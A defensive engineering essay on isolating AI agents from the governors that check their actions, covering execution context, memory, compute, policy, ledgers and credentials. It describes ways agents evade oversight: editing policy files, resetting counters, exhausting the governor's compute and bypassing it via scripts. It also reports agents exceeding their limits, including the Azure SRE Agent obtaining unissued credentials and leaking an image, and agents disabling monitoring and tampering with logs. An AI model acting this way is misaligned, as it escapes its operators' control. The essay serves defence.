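# Isolating an AI agent from the system that governs it: execution context, memory and compute

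## What the governor must be protected from

An AI agent is a language model together with the loop, tools and code through which it acts on a task. Operators increasingly let agents run programs, edit files and call outside services for hundreds of steps without review. Many operators add a governor (or governance runtime), a second piece of software that checks the agent's proposed actions against a policy while the agent runs, and allows, blocks, holds or records them.

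A governor is an ordinary program. It runs in a process on a machine, reads its policy from a file, and receives the agent's proposals over a connection. If the agent can change any of these, or can act without using the connection, the policy doesn't limit what the agent can do, even if the agent usually follows it. Enforcing the policy requires the governor and the agent to run in separate execution contexts, write to separate memory and storage, and use separate processors and other resources.

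### One action, from proposal to effect

A coding agent might read a repository, fix a bug and open a pull request (a proposed change that the repository's owners can merge or reject). The model produces text, some of which names a tool and the arguments to call it with. The harness is the program that registers the tools, calls the model in a loop and passes the tools' results back to it. The tools read files, run the test suite, fetch a web page or open the pull request. Much of this happens in a sandbox, a restricted environment that holds the agent's working copy of the repository and runs any code the model writes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses much the same division and adds the session, an append-only log of everything that happened. The systems outside the sandbox are, in this example, the code-hosting service, the package registries and the rest of the internet. The governor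 belongs somewhere between the sandbox and those systems.

An effect is any change or message that leaves the agent's environment. Opening the pull request is an effect, and so is requesting a page of documentation from a website, since the web address in the request can carry data out. Editing a file in the working copy is not an effect, because the operator can throw the copy away.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes the route a pull request takes in Agentic Workflows, a service that runs coding agents in Actions, GitHub's automation platform. When the model makes a call to open a pull request, a server writes the call to a buffer and sends nothing to the repository. The checks begin only after the agent exits. They test whether the workflow's author permitted this kind of write and whether the run has stayed under its maximum (for example, three pull requests), and they remove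 secrets and unwanted links. A separate job with its own narrow write permission then applies whatever passed.

Access decisions are made and enforced at different points along this route. The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards agency, calls these the policy decision point, which computes whether to grant access, and the policy enforcement point, which carries out the decision. In GitHub's design, the checks on the buffer are the decision point. Enforcement depends on the agent's container having read-only access to the repository and no write token, so that a write can start only from the separate job. If an engineer left the checks unchanged but gave the container a write token for convenience, the agent could push a commit without waiting for a decision. A reviewer who read only the policy would see no difference between the two systems. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating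 Systems (AOS)*, recommend treating a model's outputs "as proposals rather than commands", which depends on the enforcement point.

### The reference monitor

The requirements for such a checker are more than fifty years old. Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances, and some with none, to share the same computers. It commissioned a panel to find out what that would take, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that no commercially available system could do it safely. The companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), attributes the problem to time-sharing. Earlier machines had served one user at a time, so operators could isolate each run and protect it according to the data it handled. Time-sharing put several users' programs in main memory at once, and another program, the operating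 system, had to keep them apart.

Operating systems had controls, but their designers had assumed a benign environment in which violations were accidents. The controls worked reasonably well against accidents but failed against a user who wrote a program to modify the operating system and switch the controls off.

The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use other programs, data or devices against a list of what the user may do. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements it:

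- It must be tamper-proof. If someone can alter the check, its results mean nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If the designers suspend the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases, or that it always runs.

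Engineers now use the term trusted computing base for all the components that must work correctly for the guarantees to hold. Violating Anderson's second requirement enlarges that base. If a harness is allowed to skip the governor for calls it classifies as harmless, the harness and every library it loads become part of the base.

Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell machine. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Even if GCOS III itself is considered the checker, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

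Software automation platforms are built on a similar assumption today. GitHub explains that, by default, everything in an Actions run shares one trust domain. This is convenient and reasonable for deterministic scripts, whose steps a developer has written beforehand. But an agent chooses its steps as it goes, and in a shared trust domain it can interfere with the servers that provide its tools and read other components' authentication secrets.

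### Two ways to fail, four questions

An agent can escape a governor's control through a tamper path or a bypass path. A tamper path lets the agent change the governor's code, policy, state, keys or inputs. For example, the governor's policy file might sit in the repository that a coding agent edits. A bypass path lets the agent produce an effect without going through the governor. For example, the agent might be able to write a script that contacts the code host directly, using a token left in the sandbox.

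Real attacks fall on both sides of this division. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) sorts eleven attacks on agent products by the security principles each one violated. It lists an arbitrary-command flaw in the coding agent Amp under tamper resistance, and a data leak from Microsoft Copilot under complete mediation, the property that every effect passes through the governor, whichever tool or program produced it. The two kinds of failure need different repairs. Moving the governor to another machine closes many tamper paths but leaves an open network connection from the sandbox in place. Forcing all traffic through the governor closes that connection, but this doesn't help if the agent can edit the list of permitted destinations.

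Someone who builds or assesses a governed agent can turn this into four questions.

1. Does the governor run where the agent cannot change it? The question covers the governor's code, its running process and the files it loads at start-up. A governor that runs as a plug-in inside the harness, on a filesystem the agent can write to, fails here.
2. Does it keep its own state? Many policies depend on history. A limit of three pull requests needs a count, and the agent can reset a count that lives in its sandbox. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, give a harder case: an email to an outsider may be safe when its text draws only on a public document, and unsafe when it draws on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file. The governor can tell these apart only from a record of earlier events, and the record must be out of the agent's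 reach.
3. Does it have compute the agent cannot exhaust? A runaway test suite can fill memory that the governor also needs, and an agent could do the same on purpose. The outcome then depends on a design choice. A fail-open system lets actions through when the governor does not answer, so exhaustion becomes a bypass path. A fail-closed system stops them, so exhaustion becomes an outage.
4. Is it on every route to an effect? Checking tool calls in the harness covers one route. A program that the agent wrote and started may open its own network connection, and no tool call will announce it.

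The questions about code and state detail what it takes to make the governor tamper-proof, and the question about routes restates the requirement that the check always run. None of Anderson's three requirements directly covers compute, and current research designs may leave it out too. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent and its governor in separate hardware-isolated virtual machines, which strongly protects code and state, but it explicitly excludes denial of service from its guarantees. Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small applies to all four questions, because a reviewer can rely on a "yes" only as far as they can verify it.

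*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) condenses most of this into one formal assumption. The agent acts on the system only through requests that the checker selects. Nothing else it does, whether through files, network connections, shared memory or messages to other processes, changes the world or the internal state of a running tool. Each tool receives from the agent only the input of the call, which is fixed when the call is made. This last condition matters because if the agent could edit a file after the governor approved it and before the tool read it, the tool would use content the governor had not approved. The assumption concerns how engineers organize the system and does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

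### What to assume about the agent

An agent may be mistaken, either misreading its task or picking a harmful shortcut to a legitimate goal. Microsoft rebuilt its Azure SRE Agent, which works on production systems, after failures that involved no attacker. An agent may also be influenced through prompt injection. Everything it reads enters the same context as its operator's instructions, so an attacker who can write an issue comment or a web page can try to give it orders there. The agent may also be adversarial, either because an attacker controls it outright or because the model itself works against the controls.

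Abdollahi and colleagues design for an adversary who may control the agent from the outset, can escape the agent's sandbox, and can take over the operating-system kernel of the virtual machine around it. As evidence for taking this threat seriously, they cite an OpenAI report of agents escaping several different sandboxes during training, and audits in which some agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. A governor has to withstand such behavior regardless of the motives behind it.

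The agent's motive matters little at the governor, where a command to delete a branch looks the same whether the agent misunderstood the task, followed a planted instruction or meant harm. Anderson's panel took a similar view of people, choosing the term "malicious user" partly to avoid futile arguments over whether someone was a foreign agent or a disgruntled employee. The panel also faced the objection that worrying about such users was paranoid. Anderson replied that this very threat was keeping the Air Force from sharing its machines.

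The three cases differ in how strong a boundary they need. A read-only permission on the policy file stops an agent that would have overwritten it by mistake, but an adversarial agent can look for a flaw in the kernel that enforces the permission. A design that withstands the adversarial agent also protects the governor from the other two, but it takes more engineering and is sometimes slower. Every such design still relies on some trusted components or people. Abdollahi and colleagues trust the processor, its firmware and the user who chooses the policy, and they exclude physical attacks.

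### Why instructions are not enough

An operator could also tell the model, in its standing instructions, never to touch the policy file or contact unapproved hosts. This is worth doing because fewer bad proposals then reach the governor, but the answer to all four questions is still "no". The instruction sits in the model's context, beside untrusted text that may contradict it. It provides no protected count of past actions. It has no compute of its own, because only the model it is supposed to restrain can apply it. And it influences only what the model writes, so it can't block anything a script does when it runs an hour later.

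Training a model to refuse has the same limit. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the resulting guarantee as conditional and statistical, and point out that if a probabilistic monitor correctly denies unauthorized access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. If failures were independent, an attacker making a hundred attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Attackers can do better by searching for inputs that work. Better models will shrink the 1%, which helps, but they won't give the operator a bound on the failure rate that holds regardless of what the model reads.

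Governors that consult a language model for difficult judgments inherit part of this problem. Sharma and Shah place such classifiers outside the trusted computing base and require the mechanism that carries out the verdict to be deterministic. A wrong verdict can then release an action that the governor should have stopped, but it cannot let the agent act without a verdict.

### Isolation and authorization

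Even if all four answers are "yes", the agent can still do harm with authority that it legitimately holds. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* gives the classic example, a nearly true story about the time-sharing company Tymshare. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the compiler's directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system had checked the request and allowed it because the compiler had permission to write there.

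Nobody in this story tampered with the check or went around it. The compiler held authority from two sources, the user and its own license, and had no way to specify which one it was using. It was a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone who lacks that authority leads it to use. A coding agent that follows a planted instruction is one too. It may open a single pull request that satisfies every rule in the policy, because it is of a permitted kind, under the limit and free of secrets, but that quietly weakens a security check.

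Isolation and authorization are therefore separate properties. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ensuring that effects leave only through the monitor from deciding which effects to release. Authorization depends on isolation, because a good decision is of little use if the agent can alter it or act without it. Isolation can hold under a poor policy, unless the policy authorizes actions that can compromise the monitor, such as changes to the policy itself. Palumbo and colleagues exclude such policies from their guarantees. A coding agent with permission to change every repository in a company, including the one that holds the governor's configuration, works under such a policy. Stronger isolation does not prevent this tampering, because the governor itself approves the change.

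## Choosing where the governor runs

An operator can run the governor in the agent's own process, in a separate process on the same machine, in a separate container, on the host outside a microVM (a small, fast-starting virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel), or on a separate machine. Each move along this list removes something the agent and the governor share, and closes the tamper paths that ran through it. Moving the governor does not close bypass paths, so wherever the governor runs, the operator also has to remove the agent's ways of acting without going through it.

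### In the agent's own process

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source governor released in April 2026, usually runs as a library inside the agent's program. *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes how the toolkit attaches to existing extension points in agent frameworks, such as LangChain's callback handlers. When the model proposes a tool call, the framework passes it to the toolkit's policy engine, which checks it against the operator's rules before the tool runs.

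The best argument for this arrangement is that the governor has more detail available. A Microsoft employee posting as mosiddi (2026), in *Agent Governance Toolkit*, gives the example of a call named "delete_user_record" with a user's ID as its argument. A rule can require two people to approve any call whose name begins with "delete". Once the tool has turned that call into traffic to a database server, a checker further out has less information, perhaps only that there is an encrypted connection to a permitted address. A newer module, the Agent Control Specification, adds to this detail because it can evaluate a policy at eight points that Microsoft defines in the agent's loop, including just before the model receives its context and just after a tool returns its output.

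The governor is also easy to adopt. Developers install a package and add a few lines of configuration, without rewriting the agent. Microsoft's developers observe that people tend not to adopt optional security, and a governor this easy to install will probably reach many agents that would otherwise have none.

A remote governor would slow an agent only slightly, although Microsoft also stresses speed as a reason to run the governor inside the agent's process. A policy check there takes under 0.1 milliseconds, while Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* puts a network round trip at 1 to 10 milliseconds. For an agent that makes 300 tool calls, the added delay would total at most about three seconds, and the agent waits for a language model before most of those calls anyway.

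In exchange, the agent and the governor share memory, a user account, files, the kernel and the network. Microsoft's *Architecture* identifies the enforcement boundary as the Python interpreter, the program that executes both the agent's code and the governor's, and notes that other Python agent frameworks have the same trust boundary. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, object to the toolkit because any code with access to the interpreter can change the policy's state, skip the check or call a tool directly. They add that a hook of this kind may inspect a tool's parameters but cannot control what happens if the tool starts another program.

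How much the governor's location matters depends on what the agent can run. A model only produces text, which can't edit memory by itself. Tampering with an in-process governor requires code running in the same process, which could come from a tool that executes what the model writes, a plug-in or a compromised library. An in-process governor may be enough for an agent that files support tickets through four fixed tools, because such an agent has few ways to introduce that code. It is riskier for a coding agent, which routinely runs new code.

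For high-security deployments, Microsoft recommends running each agent in its own container with the governor inside. This helps protect the host and the other agents on it, but it doesn't protect the governor from the agent it governs, because both run in the same container.

Some failures of control can happen wherever the governor runs. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit denies an action when the policy evaluation itself fails, but it allows every action if no policies are loaded. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists other such gaps. A tool's name may match no rule, or a developer may import the governor without configuring it and get a false "governed" status. Microsoft recommends a strict mode in which every permitted action needs an explicit rule. Turning on strict mode takes much less work than moving the governor, so an operator should do it first.

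### In a separate process on the same machine

A governor that runs in its own process has its own memory, and the kernel normally stops other users' processes from writing to it. The toolkit can also run in its own process. Microsoft's *Securing OpenClaw with the Agent Governance Toolkit* includes a command that starts it as a small local server, which the agent's program can call before each action.

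What the two processes still share depends mainly on whether they run under the same user account. If they do, the agent's code can usually edit the policy file or stop the governor. The operator can prevent this by giving the governor its own account, blocking the agent's account from writing to the governor's files, and denying the agent administrator rights. These measures have almost no effect on speed. The two processes still share the kernel, the network and any files that both accounts can read.

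Two programs can communicate through an interface and still run in the same process. Zou and colleagues examined AIOS, an agent runtime that offers its services through a local web server, and found that agents submitted to the server run in threads of the server's process. Those agents share its memory and can bypass the interface.

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent obtained new credentials in an early test by reading its harness's source code, which it had no need to alter. According to Microsoft, the first design ran the harness, the code that the model wrote, the tools and the credentials on one machine. The team had inherited this layout from coding assistants, which usually have a person in the loop. The harness was supposed to fetch credentials and determine what authority the agent received, but the agent could read the harness's source code on the filesystem. When its short-lived GitHub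 token expired during a test of opening pull requests, the agent read the source, rebuilt the login procedure it found there, and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens to disk for reuse.

The agent learned from the harness's source how to acquire authority, and it obtained credentials that the harness had never issued. Write protection alone would not have prevented this, because the agent did not need to change the harness. The shared network allowed a second incident. The agent was asked to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for it, so it violated its instructions and sent the image (fortunately a test image) to a free text-recognition service on the public internet.

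Zou and colleagues propose a stronger version of the one-machine arrangement that relies on the operating system for enforcement. In AgentKernel, the agent can reach models, tools and storage only through three adapters that a separate security component controls. Before a tool starts, this component works out which files and network addresses the call may use. It installs that list in the Linux kernel through eBPF, a facility for running small, checked programs inside the kernel. Every program that the tool starts inherits the list, including programs that an in-process hook cannot follow. A privileged monitor pauses any process that violates the list.

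Zou and colleagues have measured little of their proposal. They say a full evaluation of performance and security under realistic workloads is pending. The delay from installing and removing the kernel rules at each tool call is an open question, and they have deferred formal proofs. They leave the operator to ensure that the adapters are the only route.

The design is also less strict than the objection that motivates it. Zou and colleagues treat the form of deployment as secondary and permit an embedded library, which would put the governor back in the agent's address space. They answer that the agent holds no other credentials or connections. That prevents the agent from bypassing the governor, but the agent could still tamper with it through shared memory. Their trusted computing base includes a remote registry, the kernel's eBPF subsystem and language-model classifiers. They acknowledge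 that it is large, whereas Anderson wanted a checker small enough to analyze completely.

### In a separate container

A container is a group of processes that the kernel gives a separate view of the filesystem and running processes. A sidecar is a helper program in its own container beside the agent's, usually on the same machine. In Microsoft's guide, the toolkit runs as a sidecar to OpenClaw, an open-source autonomous agent. Both containers are in one pod, a group of containers that Kubernetes (widely used software for running containers) places together. Only the sidecar mounts the policy folder, read-only, so the agent's container has no ordinary way to reach the rules.

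The two containers still share a kernel and, in a pod, a network. Microsoft's *Azure Container Apps Deployment* describes the same arrangement on another service, where both containers share a network namespace (one set of addresses and ports). The agent can therefore send requests to any port the sidecar opens. Kubernetes applies its ordinary network policies to whole pods, so an operator can't use them to give the governor access to an outside service without also giving it to the agent.

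A larger weakness of Microsoft's example is that the sidecar returns a verdict only when something calls it. OpenClaw does not call it, so the operator's orchestration code must do so before running each tool. Microsoft notes in a related guide that the sidecar "does not yet transparently intercept tool calls". An agent that has taken over the orchestration code can skip the call, describe a different action from the one it carries out, or proceed after a refusal.

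The toolkit's design adds to this dependence. It keeps no state between requests, which, as mosiddi explains, lets operators run it as a sidecar, in a serverless function or behind a load balancer. But each request must carry its own context, and in the guide's sample request the caller fills in both the agent's identity and the list of policies. Similarly, under the Agent Control Specification, the host program supplies the context and applies the verdict. A policy engine in a sidecar can therefore make the decision while enforcement stays on the agent's side. To move enforcement as well, the operator has to block the agent's other network routes and keep the credentials for consequential actions where only the sidecar, or a service behind it, can use them.

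Anyone who follows the guide should also check which rules the sidecar applies. Microsoft lists loading policy files from the mounted folder as still in development, and the toolkit allows everything by default when no policies are loaded.

The example reserves a quarter of a processor core and 256 MiB of memory for each sidecar. A hundred agents would need 25 cores and 25 GiB for governance alone. The operator must also build the container image from source and keep it up to date.

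### On the host, outside a microVM

The Azure team now keeps reasoning and orchestration in a trusted runtime, and runs the tools and the code that the model writes in a separate microVM for each agent. A narrow programming interface connects the two. Inside the microVM, the agent can freely inspect files, start processes and install packages. The systems for provisioning, tools, policy and credentials are on a different filesystem. A boundary that the model can't modify blocks outgoing traffic unless the operator has allowed it, so an attempt to send another screenshot to the text-recognition service would fail. Tools in the microVM authenticate with placeholders, which a proxy outside the microVM exchanges for real credentials.

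Microsoft chose microVMs over containers because containers share the host's kernel. For arbitrary code written by a model, the team wanted each agent to have its own kernel behind a boundary that hardware virtualization supports. If an agent in a container exploits a kernel flaw, it may expose every other container on the machine, including the governor's. An agent that does the same in a microVM gains control of only its own kernel. To escape, it would still have to break through the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart, or through a channel that the operator has opened to the host. These are usually a smaller target than a shared kernel, because a microVM's hypervisor typically offers a few simple virtual devices, while a Linux kernel offers several hundred system calls.

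The hypervisor, the physical machine and those channels remain shared. Hempel and colleagues, whose KAIROS system runs the agent in a microVM and the monitor on the host, assume that the isolation layer holds. They do not consider escapes from it, covert channels or attacks on availability. Their guarantee that every effect passes the monitor also depends on the mediated channels being the only ones. A shared folder added for convenience would break that guarantee even if the hypervisor had no flaws.

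Each microVM needs memory for its own kernel and takes time to start. Microsoft reports that its microVMs start quickly enough for interactive use. The Kubernetes project's Agent Sandbox guide describes using a pool of pre-started virtual machines to reduce the delay. This requires servers that support this kind of isolation and means paying for some machines that sit idle. Hempel and colleagues found that mediation also adds about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per network request. This is negligible compared with the time a language model call takes, but a build that made 10,000 mediated file operations one after another would take about 19 seconds longer. KAIROS avoids some of this delay by not mediating access to the agent's temporary files inside the microVM.

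### On a separate machine

If the governor runs on another machine, an agent that takes over its own host, including the hypervisor, still has not reached the governor's code or memory. But the two machines share a network and usually some administrative services, such as a login system, and the agent might use these to reach the governor's configuration. A separate processor in the same server, or memory that the hardware protects from the host, can provide part of this separation without a second machine.

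Many operators already have some controls in this position. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. For example, a payment service should enforce its own spending threshold, and a code host should block unsafe changes to a repository. These checks run outside the agent's environment and apply whether the request came from a tool call or a script the agent wrote. They have less information about the task, so they suit firm limits better than judgments about whether an action makes sense.

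A central governor can also serve many agents. Microsoft offers a version of its toolkit for this purpose, with a gateway, a policy server, a trust engine and an audit collector. An operator can then change a rule for every agent in one place. But an outage also affects every agent. It stops them all or, if the system is fail-open, leaves them ungoverned.

The network round trip of 1 to 10 milliseconds is a small part of the overhead. When the toolkit governs messages between agents on different machines, Microsoft expects 5 to 50 milliseconds per interaction, mostly for cryptographic checks and network delay. CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, notes that a network proxy for agents also adds operational work because it is one more component to secure and monitor. The proxy controls where an agent can communicate but can't evaluate what the agent intends.

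### Where the agent's loop belongs

When the governor runs outside a microVM, designers still have to decide how much of the agent to put inside. The Azure team confined the tools and the generated code but kept the agent's loop on the trusted side. Hempel and colleagues confine the whole agent, including its loop, tools, memory and every process it starts. They trust only the isolation layer, the monitor and the host.

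Keeping the loop on the trusted side preserves the detail that makes in-process governance attractive: the runtime has the name and arguments of each tool call before it runs, and can decide which tools and credentials to provide. But each tool result also returns from the microVM to the trusted runtime, which has to process data that a compromised microVM would control. The harness and its libraries become part of the trusted computing base. The operator also has to be sure that every tool goes through the check. Microsoft found and closed a gap in which an action blocked through one tool was still available through another execution channel that bypassed the hooks.

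KAIROS doesn't depend on the harness in this way. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts all reach the monitor as the same kinds of file and network operation. The agent needs no modification, so the method works for closed-source products, and nobody has to re-establish the guarantee after the agent is updated. However, the monitor has to infer more, because it receives the path or destination and the content, but no reliable account of why the agent is attempting the operation.

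The connection to the model is also exposed. Most agents use a model on a provider's servers, so everything they put in a prompt leaves the machine. Hempel and colleagues treat this connection as internal to the agent and assume that the provider does not collude with the attacker. Running the model inside the isolated environment would remove the need for this assumption, but operators who depend on a commercial frontier model usually can't do that. Under this design, a company that must keep certain files from its model provider needs another control for them.

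Anthropic has moved toward the Azure arrangement, partly for reasons other than security. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the problems of running the loop and the generated code in one container. The model could not start reasoning until the container had started, the code ran next to the credentials, and a container crash ended the run. Anthropic's Managed Agents service runs the harness apart from the sandbox, so operators can reconstruct a run from the session log. Separation can add startup time, but it can also save it, because the model can start reasoning before any container exists.

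Even with this split, the harness is a poor place to run the governor. Anthropic notes that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these can become outdated as models improve. Its engineers had added context resets to one harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks early as its context limit approached. Reviewers would struggle to keep verifying a governor inside code that engineers revise for each new model. OpenAI also warns that a harness does not inherently provide isolation. The harness may run on the customer's device, on a remote server or across both, and isolation depends on the execution environment and the controls around it.

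An operator who controls the harness can combine the two approaches by putting the loop in one confined environment, the generated code in another, and the governor outside both. The governor would receive structured tool calls from the loop and mediate the code's file access and network traffic. This requires two sandboxes per agent and a policy that covers both kinds of event, so it is probably worthwhile only where a wrong action would do serious damage. If the operator can't modify the agent, the practical choice is to confine the whole agent.

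### A table for choosing

The table assumes that the operator has closed the agent's direct routes to outside systems.

| Where the governor runs | What it still shares with the agent | What a compromised agent could affect | Running cost | When it is a reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | Address space, user account, files, kernel, network | The rules in memory, the check itself and local logs | Under 0.1 ms per check and no extra service | The agent has a few fixed tools and runs no generated code, or a stronger boundary stands behind this one |
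| A separate process on the same machine | Kernel, network and commonly readable files; also the user account, unless the operator separates it | With one account, the policy files and the governor's process; with two, whatever it can learn from readable files or reach through a kernel flaw | One more local service and a message per check | Mistakes are the main concern and the agent holds little authority |
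| A separate container or sidecar | Kernel; in a pod, also the network namespace | Any port the sidecar opens; after a kernel flaw, potentially everything on the machine | A quarter of a core and 256 MiB per agent in Microsoft's example | The operator already runs containers and accepts the risk of a kernel flaw |
| The host, outside a microVM | Hypervisor, physical machine and the channels between the two sides | Everything in its own microVM; the governor only through a flaw in the hypervisor or a channel | A kernel per agent, often a pool of idle microVMs, and 1 to 2 ms per mediated operation in KAIROS | The agent runs arbitrary code and has access to valuable systems |
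| A separate machine | Network and common administrative services | Potentially its whole host; the governor only through its network interface or a shared service | 1 to 10 ms per round trip, another system to secure, and outages that can affect many agents | A takeover of the host is a realistic concern, or many agents need one policy |

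## Separating memory, policy, credentials and logs

A governor on a separate machine can still depend on data that the agent controls, such as a count of pull requests kept in the agent's working copy. Separate processes share state whenever they use the same file, database record or piece of text.

Saved text is easy to overlook as a way for one agent to pass goals to another. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which researchers gave agents misaligned goals through their system prompts. The agents could save those goals for a later agent, even one running on a different model. When the researchers switched off the memory feature, some agents passed the goals on through shared files.

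### Policy and configuration

A governor's policy usually depends on several files besides the rules, such as the list of permitted destinations, the tool definitions, and the settings that determine which actions need approval. The operator should make all changes to these files through review, and the governor should only read them. An agent that can write to them can authorize its own next action. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the Amp case, in which the agent could edit the settings file that listed the commands it could run without approval. They recommend making such files immutable to the agent and requiring human approval for any change.

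This layout is common. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. With approval prompts switched off, each agent wrote to its own settings file in all five runs, and Gemini CLI also did so in a more restricted mode. The experiment showed only that the agents could write to the files, not that the tools would adopt the changes.

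*AGATE* (2026) presents a defense that tracks where an agent's data came from. It lists the defense's own configuration and state among the assets to protect, along with credentials and memory. The operator supplies permissions outside the conversation, so nothing the agent reads or writes can grant them.

Some designs let a language model write part of the policy, because a rule for fixing one bug can be much narrower than a rule for every task. *Trident* (2026) places a fixed root policy above the rules that the model writes. Every call has to pass the root policy, so a bad model-written rule can't permit anything the operator hasn't already allowed. This guarantee holds only if the root policy can't change during the run and every call reaches the check.

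Whether the agent should be allowed to read the policy is less clear. An agent that knows about the limit of three pull requests won't waste effort on a fourth. But Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) warn in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that an agent with access to its own policy scores, long-term memory and a goal that conflicts with the policy could learn to take steps that each score low but together achieve a prohibited result. They consider this unlikely for the agents of early 2026, but call that assumption fragile. A reasonable compromise is probably to give the agent the rules in plain language and a short reason for each refusal, but keep scores and thresholds on the governor's side.

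The clearest sign of tampering with the policy is a mismatch between the version the governor has loaded and the version the operator approved. Kaptein and colleagues recommend recording the active policy version at every step. A sudden drop in refusals is weaker evidence, since the agent may have started an easier task.

### The governor's record of the task

Kaptein and colleagues give the most explicit account of what a governing system must store, although their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. In their framework, each policy is a function that takes the agent's identity, its steps so far, its proposed action, and a ledger covering all the organization's agents. The function returns the probability that the action would violate the policy.

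For each active task, the ledger holds the highest sensitivity level of the data the agent has accessed, the information barriers it has activated, and a record of which agents delegated work to others. An information barrier might separate a bank's advisers, who know about a pending deal, from its traders. If an agent that has read the deal's documents proposes to delegate work to a trading agent, the governor needs the ledger's records to recognize the problem. The governor updates the ledger after each tool call or delegation. It also keeps a few values for each task, such as the number of steps and whether a person has given approval, so it doesn't have to reread the whole history before each decision.

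The governor combines several policies by computing v = 1 − ∏(1 − π), where each π is one policy's score and v is the probability that the action violates at least one of them. One of the example policies scores any outgoing message by dividing the highest sensitivity level the agent has accessed by the highest level possible. If an agent has read a level-4 file on a five-point scale and tries to send an email, this policy returns 0.8. If a second policy returns 0.1, the combined score is 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82, and the governor would probably block the email. But if the agent can reset the ledger's sensitivity entry to zero, it can lower the combined score to 0.1 and send the email.

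Inspecting the policy and the code will not reveal the problem, because neither has changed. Kaptein and colleagues require policies to be deterministic so that an auditor can reproduce every decision, but an auditor who repeats this calculation from the altered ledger also gets 0.1. To detect the tampering, someone can compare the ledger with a source that the agent can't write to, such as the file server's access log. A count that goes down during a task is another sign of tampering.

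The governor must also check that the running agent is the one the operator registered. At registration, it computes a cryptographic hash of the agent's definition. This hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the definition changes. At the start of each task, the governor hashes the running definition and rejects the agent if the two hashes differ. Legitimate changes, such as a revised prompt or a new tool, require a new registration, which retires the old hash. For this to work, the governor must store the registered hash itself and read the definition that actually runs, not a copy that the agent supplies.

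Even then, the check would miss a helper program that the agent writes halfway through a task, because it runs at the start. It may also miss changes in outside tools. Microsoft found that a server offering tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, could silently expand what it did after the operator had approved it, and that the protocol had no way to detect the change.

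A ledger that the agent can't edit directly can still contain false records if the governor fills it with the agent's own statements. For example, the agent could report an approval that no one gave, and the governor would record it. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), the governor's side obtains facts such as approvals and document versions directly from the services that issue them. The agent may pass along an identifier, but it can't obtain or alter the fact itself. An approval must also name the exact effect it covers, so that the agent can't combine a genuine approval for one action with the details of another.

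Hempel and colleagues apply a similar rule to the origin of data. Their monitor keeps a list of values that the agent has received from trusted sources, and nothing the agent sends out can add to the list. When the agent writes a file, the file inherits the labels of everything the agent has read so far. Otherwise, the agent could copy a sensitive document into a new file and read it back as harmless text. But the monitor recognizes values by matching them, so it can miss a value that the agent has deliberately transformed.

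A governor that serves many agents also has to keep its own copies consistent. In the implementation Kaptein and colleagues describe, ledger updates reach concurrent agents with some delay, so the governor may miss a violation when many agents act at once. They suggest strict consistency for the most sensitive barriers, though this requires extra coordination.

### Credentials

An agent needs to use credentials but rarely needs to read them. Operators often put them in environment variables, which any process under the same user account can usually read. Li and colleagues confirmed this for all three coding tools. When they asked the agents to read such a secret, two agents printed it in nine of their ten combined runs, and the third masked it every time. The masking came from the model, since nothing in the tool required it.

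Restricting network destinations does not solve the problem. A stolen GitHub token is most useful at GitHub, which a coding agent has to reach anyway. When Microsoft moved the Azure SRE Agent's tools into microVMs, it therefore adopted a rule that the sandbox may use credentials but never hold them. A push to a repository works as follows:

1. The agent runs an ordinary git command. Microsoft did not rewrite git, which asks for a credential in its usual way.
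2. Git receives an opaque handle, a placeholder that is worthless outside Microsoft's egress proxy, the relay through which all outgoing traffic must pass.
3. Git sends its request with the handle in place of a credential, and the request arrives at the proxy.
4. The proxy checks that the tool call which asked for the handle is still active, that the request is going to the authorized repository, that the operation is the approved one, and that nobody has used the handle before.
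5. If every check passes, the proxy inserts a short-lived credential into the request and sends it on. The handle then stops working.

A handle for one repository doesn't work for another in the same organization, and a handle for pushing one branch carries no administrative rights. The real credential stays out of the microVM's files, environment and memory, and out of the model's context and logs. Renewal happens outside the microVM, so an expired token no longer gives the agent a reason to rebuild the login procedure.

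The proxy becomes part of the trusted computing base, since it can obtain every credential the agent uses. But it is also a good place to detect misuse. A handle that arrives late, a second time or with the wrong destination is worth investigating, and so is any use of a real credential from an address other than the proxy's.

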